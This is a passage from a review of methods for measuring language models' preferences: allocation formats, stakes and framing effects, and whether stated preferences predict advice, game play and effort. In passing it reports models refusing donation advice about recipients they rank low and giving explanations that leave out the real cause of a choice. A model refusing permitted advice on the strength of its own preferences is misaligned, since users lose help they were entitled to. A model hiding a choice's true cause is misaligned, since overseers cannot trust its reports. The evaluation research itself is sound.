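No published study appears to have tested one current model with all these formats and measured how repeatable each format's results are and how well they predict later behaviour. Yang and colleagues come closest, but they used old models, and their simulated voters took no further actions that could be compared with their votes.

A study comparing these formats should give each one the same number of queries. Asking about every pair of 24 options in both orders takes 552 queries, enough to collect 552 allocations. Bottomley and colleagues found that, in people, one point allocation was less reliable than one set of ratings. The same may be true of models, but a fairer comparison would test whether hundreds of allocations are less reliable than the same number of pairwise choices.

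The table gives the number of queries needed to cover 24 options once, without repeats. The errors were found in studies of people as well as models.

| Format | What it records | Queries | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | A score for each option | 24 | Ties and scale drift |
| Ratings averaged over token probabilities | A decimal score for each option | 24 | Scale drift; some services hide the probabilities |
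| Ranking | An order without distances | 1 | Sensitive to list order and labels; can't show ties or cycles |
| Pairwise choices | The winner of each pair | 552 | Letter bias; strengths depend on the assumed noise |
| Token scores for pairs | The log-odds in each pair | 552 | Letter bias; scale differs between models; irrelevant options change the gaps |
| Prices | An amount of money for each option | 24 | Large possible winnings push prices up; depends on the value of money |
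| Point allocation | Each option's share of a fixed total | 1 | Less repeatable than ratings in people; weak models exceed the total; depends on what a point buys |
| Quadratic voting | Votes with a rising price | 1 | Harder to understand; a small budget makes answers less accurate |

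## How much do wording and the size of the stake change the answer?

A model can answer two versions of a question differently without making a mistake. Someone who would gamble $10 may sensibly refuse to gamble $10 million, and this isn't a framing effect because the payoffs have changed. A small change in wording can also add information. So for each effect, an evaluator has to ask whether an agent that had fixed preferences and understood both versions would have answered them the same way.

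### Larger stakes

Wang and colleagues, who gave budget tasks to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also varied the promised payment. In their standard prompt for the risk tasks, they told the model to maximize its payoff, which would depend on one of its 25 decisions, picked at random. When they left out the payment and told the model to choose whatever it liked most, GPT-4o's consistency score fell only from 1.000 to 0.996. The other models' scores didn't change substantially either.

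Larger payments did lower Qwen's scores. The researchers multiplied the exchange rates between points and dollars by 10, 100 and 1,000.

| Qwen's consistency score | Standard stakes | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tasks | 0.980 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.802 |
| Social tasks | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.968 | 0.935 |

This inconsistency looks like an error. Higher stakes might reasonably make an agent more cautious, but the stakes were the same throughout a run, so a cautious agent's 25 choices would still fit a single utility function. The worked example in the prompt may have contributed to the error, because its exchange rates stayed at 0.8 and 0.2 while the rates in the questions became as much as a thousand times larger.

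Wang and colleagues recommend seven tactics for such experiments. The small models' scores clearly support two of them: asking one task at a time, and letting the model write its own numbers instead of picking from a list. They also recommend using the default temperature with a fixed random seed, adding examples and comprehension questions for complex tasks, and reporting the share of invalid answers. They advise against personas unless the study is about personas, and they keep the payment scheme mainly so that results are comparable with human experiments.

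Larger stakes can change newer models' attitude to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a gamble with two equally likely payoffs, one 50% below the average and one 50% above it. They looked for the sure amount that each model treated as equally good. The table shows how much of the average payoff each model would give up for certainty.

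| Model | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |

Sonnet valued a gamble between $5 million and $15 million at about $7.6 million. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every scale.

Economic theory predicts that an agent with some money of its own will grow more cautious as the stakes rise. A bettor with logarithmic utility and $100,000 would give up almost nothing at $10 but 13% at $10 million. With the more cautious utility −1/*w*, it would give up 25% at $10 million. The discounts at $10 are harder to justify. With logarithmic utility, giving up 5% at $10 makes sense only for an agent with about $15 in total.

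An evaluator can remove some of this ambiguity by stating how much money the decision maker has. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) varies the decision maker's wealth and occupation in prompts about the St. Petersburg game. The game's average payoff is infinite, but people bid only small amounts to play it.

Changing the units of every payoff is a stricter test, because in theory it should make no difference. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Five models played ten-round games against copies of themselves, with all penalties multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage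 points across the scales, while Grok 4.20's varied by 64 points, from 27% to 91%.

The largest changes came with very small penalties. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more after the prompt called them selfish than after it called them cooperative. Claude and Gemini did the opposite at larger scales. The small penalties wouldn't explain why calling a model selfish made it more cooperative, though a model might reasonably care less about a tiny penalty.

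### Promised rewards and penalties

A promised reward could improve a model's performance, change how sure it has to be before it answers, or change how confident it sounds. Accuracy alone can't separate these effects, because a model that declines the questions it is least sure about will be right more often on the rest without knowing anything more.

Promising models money doesn't seem to improve their performance. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight kinds of task, such as sums and small sudokus, 20 times each. Accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt said there was no payment and 68.6% when it promised $0.50 per correct answer. With 3,680 answers to each version, the study would probably have detected a gain of more than about three percentage points.

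Some models can reason at greater or lesser length before answering, so Belotti and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that a model has no effort to adjust because every query sets off a fixed computation. Their experiment left little room for effort to vary, since they set adjustable models to high reasoning effort and capped every answer at 2,048 tokens.

In a small experiment, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same maths problems with prompts that praised either caution or confidence. Its hidden reasoning was about 550 characters longer when the prompt praised caution. At the higher reasoning setting, it got 19 of 24 answers right when the prompt praised caution and 16 when it praised confidence, a difference that could easily be chance. At the medium setting, it got 15 right with either prompt.

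The way the model expressed itself changed more. When the prompt praised caution, the model hedged in 13% to 17% of answers, compared with 4% when the prompt praised confidence, and it gave four confident wrong answers instead of eight. These counts are small too, but they suggest that praising confidence may make a model's statements bolder without increasing what it knows.

Rewards and penalties can also shift the decision threshold, though not always by the right amount. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini how many points it would get for a correct answer, a wrong one and "I don't know". Whenever it declined to answer a factual question, they made it guess to see whether it would have been right. For each set of payoffs, the second column gives the minimum chance of being right that makes answering worthwhile.

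| Points for right, wrong, "I don't know" | Best threshold | Would-be mistakes it declined | Correct answers it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1, −1, 40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Making the penalty a hundred times larger should have led the model to decline nearly every question, but it had almost no effect. Offering 40 points for "I don't know" made the model decline many more questions, but still too few. It should have declined them all, since an answer could earn at most 1 point, but it answered two thirds of the questions it would get right. When Zong and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by the same factor, the model's behaviour barely changed, which is correct. The payoffs didn't affect its knowledge, since the figures in every row imply that it would have got 55% or 56% of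 the questions wrong if it had answered them all.

The model may have been responding to how prominent each option was rather than to its value. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gives stronger evidence of this from 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average, but 91% when an added line limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, two paraphrases of the 75% rule produced rates of 10% and 35%.

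Responding to the extra line is partly reasonable, because a model may not otherwise realize that it can decline. Ignoring the threshold would also be reasonable for a model that thought nearly all its answers had less than a 50% chance of being right. But without the extra line, the models' rate of declining was 5.5 points lower at the higher threshold, which no fixed set of beliefs can justify. Stronger models do somewhat better. According to the same paper, the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested declined more as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

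### Prices inferred from choices

An evaluator can avoid promising the model anything by watching how it trades money against other things. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* tested this with 240 pairs of hotel rooms. The model had to choose one room from each pair on behalf of a user. The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night.

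The researchers assumed that a room's utility is a weighted sum of its features and that the model is more likely to choose the room with the higher utility. They estimated the weights, or coefficients, from the choices. Each feature's coefficient *β* was per standard deviation *σ* of that feature, so the price of a feature is

(*β*<sub>feature</sub>/*σ*<sub>feature</sub>) ÷ (−*β*<sub>price</sub>/*σ*<sub>price</sub>).

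For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the coefficients per standard deviation were 9.94 for club access and −13.25 for price. The standard deviation was 0.5 for club access, which half the rooms had, and HK$566 for price. Club access therefore added 9.94/0.5 = 19.88 units of utility, and each extra Hong Kong dollar subtracted 13.25/566 = 0.0234. Dividing 19.88 by 0.0234 gives a value of about HK$849 for club access, compared with HK$437 for human guests in an earlier study.

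The overall noise in the choices cancels out of this ratio, so temperature shouldn't affect it much. Prices were indeed broadly similar at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, although Llama 3.3 70B's varied considerably from run to run.

Swapping the order of the two rooms in every pair had a larger effect on some prices. The table lists prices in Hong Kong dollars, first for the original order, then for the swapped order.

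| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874, then 1,529 | 1,349, then 1,473 | 849, then 725 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616, then 1,234 | 712, then 747 | 439, then 403 |
| Harbour view | 511, then 193 | 116, then 365 | 264, then 241 |

Three paraphrases of the prompt produced the same ranking of models. Gemini's prices changed least and Llama's changed most, and some of Llama's became negative. Quoting prices in US dollars made little difference to most estimates, though GPT-4o then put a more extreme price on club access. The method failed altogether for smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tended to pick the first room whatever it offered, and some of their choices implied that they preferred to pay more.

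The length of a description strongly affected the price in all three large models. Cutting a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails lowered the price of club access by about half. This may be reasonable, since a guest who reads only "access to the hotel club" has less reason to want it. Adding text about sunsets and famous people's boats roughly doubled the price of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. An evaluator who compares charities should therefore describe them all in similar detail.

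Personas produced the strangest prices. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's estimated price for club access rose to HK$92,562. Its choices were reasonable, because such a traveller has little reason to care about price. But the estimate is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, which is close to zero when price barely affects the choices, so the result is enormous. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the researchers couldn't estimate any prices.

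Showing the model three past choices in which the user had picked the more expensive room also multiplied the price of club access by between 6 and 10. Such examples are evidence about what the user wants, so some increase is justified. To test for mere anchoring, an evaluator would have to change the numbers in an example unrelated to the user's tastes. Wang and colleagues found that removing their worked example made no significant difference to consistency on the risk tasks, but they didn't test whether the model's allocations moved towards the example's split of 90 and 10.

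### Gains, losses and paraphrases

A 90% chance that a treatment works is the same as a 10% chance that it fails, so a model should give the same advice in both cases. But people tend to avoid risks when a question describes outcomes as gains and to take them when it describes the same outcomes as losses, as *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

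*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested this with seven models and 6,644 sets of high-stakes questions. Switching between gain and loss wording changed the recommendation in 32% of the sets. But 98% of the changes were to or from "uncertain" rather than between "yes" and "no", most often from "uncertain" with gain wording to "no" with loss wording. The wording seems to have affected how readily models gave a definite answer, much as the word "bet" did in weaker models. Putting every probability into one standard form reduced the rate of changes from 34% to 7%.

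Some differences between gain and loss scenarios come from what is at stake rather than from framing. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that the kind of gain or loss also mattered. A model might gamble with money but not with lives, for example, so the study also included a version with only the mathematics.

Some recent models are almost immune to paraphrase in simple gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues offered a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an invented currency, or a sure amount between 5 and 15. They wrote 37 versions with the same information and 31 with an extra sentence that shouldn't matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 switched to the sure amount at practically the same point every time. Claude Opus 5's switching point varied by about 0.9 tokens in each set, even without the most extreme fifth of the versions. It moved by 1.5 tokens when the prompt showed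 all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time. (One sentence in the paper calls Opus the most stable model, but its figures measure variation, so Opus is the least stable.)

This stability may reflect arithmetic rather than a settled preference. A model that calculates the gamble's average payoff of 10 tokens and compares it with the sure amount will give the same answer however the prompt words the gamble. Earlier GPT models were closer to risk neutrality when they could reason first or see all the options together, which fits this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were stable with tokens, but it still became more cautious with millions of dollars.

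The models did respond to some changes that ought to matter. Kimi K3 treated the gamble as worth 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself but only 7.8 when choosing for a person. This makes sense if the model treats people as risk-averse. Four of the nine models made no such distinction. Mikaelson and colleagues also gave the tokens a use, such as more computing power for a model or $10 per token for a person. Choices changed reliably in 20 of 42 usable comparisons, and 18 of those changes were towards the sure amount.

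### Controls

The main control is to spread repeated samples over several wordings. Suppose that a model's allocation to the nets varies with a standard deviation of 5 points between wordings and 10 points between repeated answers to the same wording. With *m* wordings and *n* answers to each, the standard error of the average is

√(5²/*m* + 10²/(*mn*)).

A hundred answers to one wording give a standard error of 5.1 points, while ten answers to each of ten wordings give 1.9 points. More samples of a single wording cannot bring the error below 5 points. The evaluator should average only over wordings that ask the same question and report the variation between them as well as the average.

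Several other controls deal with particular effects:

- **Shuffle the order and the labels.** List order changed simulated votes on Zurich's budget as well as hotel prices. Three charities have only six possible orders, so an evaluator can use them all.
- **Rescale the budget.** If value grows with the logarithm of the points, a split of 60, 30 and 10 out of 100 should become 222, 111 and 37 out of 370. An answer of 220, 110 and 40 suggests that the model likes round numbers.
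- **Vary the worked example.** Its numbers should be on the same scale as those in the question, and different prompts should contain different numbers. If the answers follow the example, the model is anchoring on it.
- **State what the stake means.** The prompt should give the decision maker's wealth, the value of a point and the person who benefits.

An evaluator should test these changes together instead of one at a time, since payoff size and persona interacted strongly in the prisoner's dilemma. The number of prompts grows quickly as changes are combined. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) uses 324 questions per model to combine three basic gambles, presented in several ways, with gain and loss wording, two option orders and three instructions about explanations.

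The evaluator should also make changes that ought to alter the answer, such as adding a worthless option, as in the budget tasks, or raising the penalty for a mistake. Controls for wording and order alone would not catch a model that always writes 60, 30 and 10.

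## Do elicited preferences predict choices in other situations?

Evaluators usually measure a model's preferences to predict something else, such as what the model will recommend to a user or how it will act when it controls a budget. A high consistency score doesn't show that the preferences will predict such behavior, because it only compares the model's allocations with one another. So far, elicited preferences have predicted models' advice well, their play in games less well, and the quality of their work hardly at all.

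### Advice, refusals and effort

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models, which they don't name. They measured each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients by asking about all 2,556 pairs. They also had each model rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer. For every model, this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with the order from the paired comparisons.

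In separate conversations, the models then gave a user advice about donations. Their preferences predicted which of two recipients they recommended (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) and how they divided $100,000 among all 36 recipients (0.80 to 0.91). The high correlations aren't surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are very similar questions. The correlations for the split may be slightly lower because of ties, since a model dividing money among so many recipients will probably give several of them the same round sum.

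Refusals are a more interesting test, because the models weren't prompted to act on their preferences by refusing. All five models more often refused to give donation advice when it involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

The models' preferences did not consistently predict how well they performed. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes/no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required the models to act as agents, preferences made no detectable difference.

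Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the same effect in writing. They fitted utilities to seven models' pairwise choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had, and correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Three judge models, which were not shown the outcomes, compared entries written for an outcome the writer ranked high with entries written for one it ranked low.

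The entries for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). When the prompt instead urged the models to do well, their entries beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement.

But most of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, so even a low-ranked outcome was usually a good one. A model might really prefer to save one group over another and still have no reason to write a worse essay for the second group. Entries that would fund a harmful cause did worse, beating entries with no cause only 40.5% of the time, even with refusals excluded. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this result may reflect safety training rather than the measured utilities.

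### From choice tasks to social dilemmas

A model can recommend a generous donation without giving up any of its own money, even fictional money. Abels and colleagues tested whether preferences from their fifteen choice tasks held in social dilemmas, games in which players can do better together if each gives something up. Ten of the tasks came from research on people and five were new. In the budget tasks, the model divided tokens between itself and either someone else or an environmental cause, at varying exchange rates. In the price lists, it chose between keeping some number of tokens and sending 10 to the cause.

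There were three games:

- **Public goods game:** a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the partner, so the total usually grows.
- **Collective-risk dilemma:** if the players' contributions don't reach a threshold, both risk losing part of what they kept.
- **Common-pool resource dilemma:** both players draw on a shared stock, which collapses if they take too much.

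Each game lasted one to five rounds. In each round the model received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. Its partner was a simple program, and the prompt explained the program's rule. Choices could also help or harm the environment by a stated number of units.

Abels and colleagues assumed that the model values an outcome at

*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *g*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*,

up to a constant factor. *X* is the model's own tokens, *Y* the partner's tokens and *E* the environmental benefit. The weight on money is *m*, and *a* is the partner's share of that weight. The weight *g* is positive for a model that dislikes inequality and negative for one that likes it, and *e* is the weight on the environment. The sizes of *m*, *g* and *e* add up to 1, so only their ratios matter. If *e* is twice *m*, for example, one unit of environmental benefit is worth two tokens.

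Suppose that in the last round of a public goods game, each token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to the model and 0.8 to its partner. Ignoring inequality and the environment, contributing a token changes the model's utility by *m*[0.8*a* − 0.4(1 − *a*)], which is positive when *a* is above 1/3. A model that cares equally about both players (*a* = 1/2) should therefore contribute everything, and a selfish model (*a* = 0) should contribute nothing.

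A low contribution doesn't prove selfishness, though. The model may have ignored the later rounds, repeated its last move out of habit or simply picked a bad number. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated five kinds of imperfection together with the preferences:

- how reliably the model picks the better option
- how heavily it discounts later rounds
- how often it looks only one round ahead
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last move
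- how often it chooses at random

The choice tasks have no later rounds, so only the first and last of these apply. The chance that the model picks option *j* out of *n* is then

(1 − *ε*) × exp(*βU<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ exp(*βU<sub>k</sub>*) + *ε*/*n*,

where *ε* is the share of random choices, *β* is how reliably the model follows its utility the rest of the time, and the sum runs over all *n* options.

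Preferences and errors affect choices in different ways. Selfishness lowers contributions even in a one-round game, whereas short-sightedness can matter only when there are rounds left to play. Randomness can make the model choose differently when it faces the same situation again, so the researchers ran 100 of each game's 500 scenarios ten times. They acknowledge that different mixtures of preference and error can sometimes explain the same choices.

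Without a persona, the models weighted their own and others' tokens equally in the choice tasks but not in the games, where they also put much less weight on the environment. A model that weights both equally (*a* = 0.5) and puts no weight on inequality gives tokens to whoever gains the most from them, so the equal weighting in the tasks differs from the habit of splitting everything evenly that other studies found.

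Abels and colleagues tested whether bad planning alone explained the gap by using the preferences from the tasks to predict play in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted.

They then repeated everything with 24 personas, such as someone who cares only about their own income, or someone who cares equally about other people and the environment. One persona cared about nothing, so it had no target weights. For the others, the table compares the weights implied by their instructions with the average estimates.

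| Weight in the instructions | Estimate from the tasks | Estimate from the games |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the money weight: 0 | 0.009 | 0.052 |
| Partner's share of the money weight: 1 | 0.958 | 0.929 |
| Money: 0 | 0.016 | 0.085 |
| Money: 1 | 0.626 | 0.984 |
| Environment: 0 | 0.209 | 0.029 |
| Environment: 1 | 0.945 | 0.762 |

The large differences between personas persisted in both settings. The correlation between instructed and estimated weights was 0.83 for the tasks and 0.87 to 0.92 for the games. But the models appeared to care more about the environment in the tasks than in the games. In the tasks, personas with no interest in the environment still gave it a weight of about 0.2, and those told to care only about money gave money a weight of 0.63.

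The figure of 0.762 averages 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.879 in the public goods game and only 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma. Restraint in the common-pool dilemma often protects both the player's earnings and the stock, so choices there may not clearly show the model's preference between the two.

Play in one game was a better guide to play in another. The researchers estimated a model's preferences and errors in one game and used them unchanged to predict its moves in a second. Their benchmark was an imaginary player who knew the persona's exact weights and played perfectly. The transferred estimates predicted the model's moves at least as accurately as the benchmark, except for Qwen in the common-pool dilemma and for Muse when the estimates went from that game to the public goods game, where they did slightly worse. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted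 play in the other two games.

Preferences measured in one game generally matched those from another game better than preferences from the tasks did. The gap was larger for the weights on money and the environment, and small for the weight on inequality. So the tasks predicted some of the differences between personas, but not how selfishly a model would play without a persona.

The comparison slightly favors the games because they resemble one another much more than they resemble the tasks. Each game has the same eleven moves, an active partner and a similar description of a community. Abels and colleagues also used only one description of each game, so part of the gap could come from wording.

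Their results don't show whether budget tasks predicted play better than the other tasks, because the researchers pooled all fifteen tasks into one estimate and reported no results for single tasks. About 65 of the 220 questions involved dividing a budget. In these, the model picked from a list of ready-made divisions, a format that made small models less consistent in earlier experiments. Fitting the budget tasks and price lists separately to the same data would be an easy next step.

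### Letting models answer "it depends"

Forcing a model to choose can make predictions less accurate by recording a preference where the model has none. To measure how much this matters in 24 models, Mahajan and colleagues added the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". They used 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, drawn by other researchers from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model compared the values in pairs, then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflict. The team ranked the values by each method and correlated the rankings.

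| Answers allowed when comparing values | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two options only | Two options only | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers too | Two options only | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers too | Neutral answers too | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers dropped neutral answers before ranking the values. When models compared values in the abstract, this removed the comparisons in which they had no real preference, so the remaining ones predicted the models' actions better. More capable models also had higher correlations under this protocol (0.58 across 16 models), but not under the other two.

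In the dilemmas, dropping neutral answers often left too little data for a ranking. Some models answered neutrally nearly every time, so their rankings depended on a few unusual cases. The same can happen with the abstract comparisons, where between 48% and 100% of answers were neutral. The 16 values form 120 pairs, and a model that is neutral on 90% of them has only 12 decisive pairs, fewer than the number of values. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that the model acts against its values. Even with complete rankings, a correlation across 16 items must reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so the increase for Llama alone is weaker evidence than the pattern across models.

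Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This raised the correlation for a few models and lowered it for many, including all the Claude models.

A budget allocation might do better, though nobody appears to have tested this. A model that is indifferent between honesty and kindness can give each 50 points, and one with a slight preference can give them 55 and 45. The evaluator could keep both answers, so the ranking wouldn't depend on the few that remain after discarding the rest.

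An even split between two values probably wouldn't show whether a model weights them equally everywhere or favors different ones in different situations. A model that strongly favors honesty in a courtroom and kindness at a deathbed may well answer 50–50 when asked about the two values in the abstract, as a model that is indifferent between them would. Equal splits are also a common default. An evaluator would have to ask for the split in many situations and see whether it stays at 50–50 or swings between 90–10 and 10–90.

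### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked language models 23 general questions, each in about ten wordings, and also had them choose in concrete scenarios. For each question, they compared the share of general answers that followed a principle with the share of scenario choices that followed it. The two shares differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, although it did choose in the scenarios.

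Some of the gap must be due to chance, because an absolute difference can't be negative. A model that chose every answer by coin flip would show an average gap of about 18 points with ten answers of each kind.

Some of the apparent contradictions are also compatible with a consistent preference. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five. When swerving would hit two people, it kept the car on course. Gu, Wang and Han count this as a departure from its principle, but the general question was only about sacrificing one person. A model with a graded preference could accept one death to save five but refuse two, and a yes/no question can't show how many deaths it would accept.

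Another of their general questions was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. This asks for the model's belief about people, not its own preference. In the scenarios, the model answered as a man called Peter or a woman called Kate. It chose the more attractive partner for Peter and the richer one for Kate, and explained the choice for Kate by compatibility without mentioning gender. This is a good demonstration of a stereotype and of an explanation that leaves out the real cause, but it doesn't show that the model acted against its own preferences. In *Lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, Nottingham, who co-wrote the study of neutral answers, also objects to these role-playing prompts.

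### What will a model give up?

Asking a model to make a trade-off measures the strength of a preference more directly than asking it about a general principle, because the evaluator can make an option worse until the model stops choosing it. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on nine models. Each model picked 1, 2 or 3, received that many points and was told to get as many as it could. The prompt also said that picking 3 would cause the model momentary pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another version, the researchers told the model that picking 2 would bring it pleasure.

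Without pain or pleasure, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs. With them, four models showed at least one clear trade-off, taking the third point when the pain or pleasure was weak and giving it up once the intensity was high enough. The researchers fitted a curve to find the intensity at which a model would take the point half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices changed abruptly. Each extra step of pain on the 10-point scale multiplied its odds of taking the point by 0.06, enough to lower the chance from 50% to about 6% in one step. For Llama 3.1 8B the factor was 0.90, which would lower the chance only from 50% to 47%.

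The trade-offs were not consistent across models or scales. Only Command R+ made them for both pain and pleasure, whether the intensity was given in numbers or words. Even then, it went back to taking the point when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it didn't treat that word as the top of the scale. GPT-4o traded off points against pain rated in numbers but not against pain described in words. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 always avoided pain and always chose points over pleasure, regardless of intensity.

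Keeling and colleagues suspect that training explains much of this, since developers train models to avoid harm and to pursue the user's goal, which here was points. They don't claim that the models felt anything. A model could represent how strongly pain motivates people and use this to choose as a person would, without pain motivating the model. Avoiding pain also always meant giving up one point. Varying the number of points would show how much pain it takes for a model to give up two points or ten.

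According to Slama and colleagues, Mikaelson and colleagues offered models trade-offs specific to AI systems in a later study, from 2025, and found that most had no unified set of preferences.

*Do LLMs have stable preferences* describes how Anthropic measured task preferences for the Claude 4 system card, the document it published about the model's testing. Anthropic turned pairwise choices between tasks into ratings and set opting out at zero, so a positive rating means that the model prefers the task to opting out. The ratings don't measure how much the model would give up to do a task it prefers. To measure that, Anthropic would have to attach a drawback to the preferred task, such as lost points or a less helpful answer to someone else, and increase it until the model switched.

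### Poor measurement, or a preference that depends on context?

When a measured preference fails to predict behaviour, the measurement may be bad, or the model may simply prefer different things in different situations.

If bad measurement is the problem, better methods should improve the predictions, as they did when Mahajan and colleagues let models give neutral answers about abstract values. Another example is *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the four medical tasks from their work on stated probabilities. The researchers asked each model how bad it considered a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred decision, and also estimated these judgments from its decisions. The table shows how often the model's decision was the best one, given its stated probability and each set of judgments. For the last column,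 the researchers gave the model the true probability in the prompt and estimated the judgments again.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs estimated from decisions | The same, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

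Random guessing among the three possible actions would match a third of the decisions, so the costs reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did worse than chance. The estimated costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were then used to explain. Still, the gap is large for three of the four models, which suggests that asking a model for its trade-offs is a poor way to learn them.

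However, noise in the measurements can't fully explain these results. Slama and colleagues' two ways of measuring preferences agreed at 0.91 or better, and Zhou and Ackerman's utilities predicted 94% of new choices. If preferences measured this well had much effect on the quality of the work, that effect should have shown up.

There is also direct evidence that context changes preferences. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt, the models deferred less often, as if their preference against deferring had grown stronger. This happened even when the number was the model's own earlier estimate, which should have added no new information. The researchers also predicted how much the true probability would improve the models' decisions if it only corrected their beliefs. Those predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75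 when the predictions also allowed preferences to change.

Such changes can be quite regular. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a choice that included a premium option and varied the reason for buying. Every model chose the premium option more often when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. People show the same tendency. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account is a weaker reason to choose something better than buying a special treat, but it still raised the share of premium choices by 36%.

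The gap between Abels and colleagues' tasks and games seems to come more from the change in context than from noise, because the models became more selfish in all three games and the estimates carried over from one game to the next. But it could also come from a consistent error in the tasks, like the one that makes people put higher prices on bets they wouldn't choose. An evaluator who changes the format along with the situation can't tell whether the context or such an error caused the gap.

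An evaluator could separate the effects of format and situation by testing each format in each situation. For example, a model could divide money among the three charities and also choose between them in pairs, once as an adviser to a donor and once as the manager of a fund. If the division and the pairwise choices disagree in the same way in both roles, at least one of the formats mismeasures the preference. If they agree within each role but both change between roles, the preference depends on the role, and the evaluator should measure it in the role the model will actually have.
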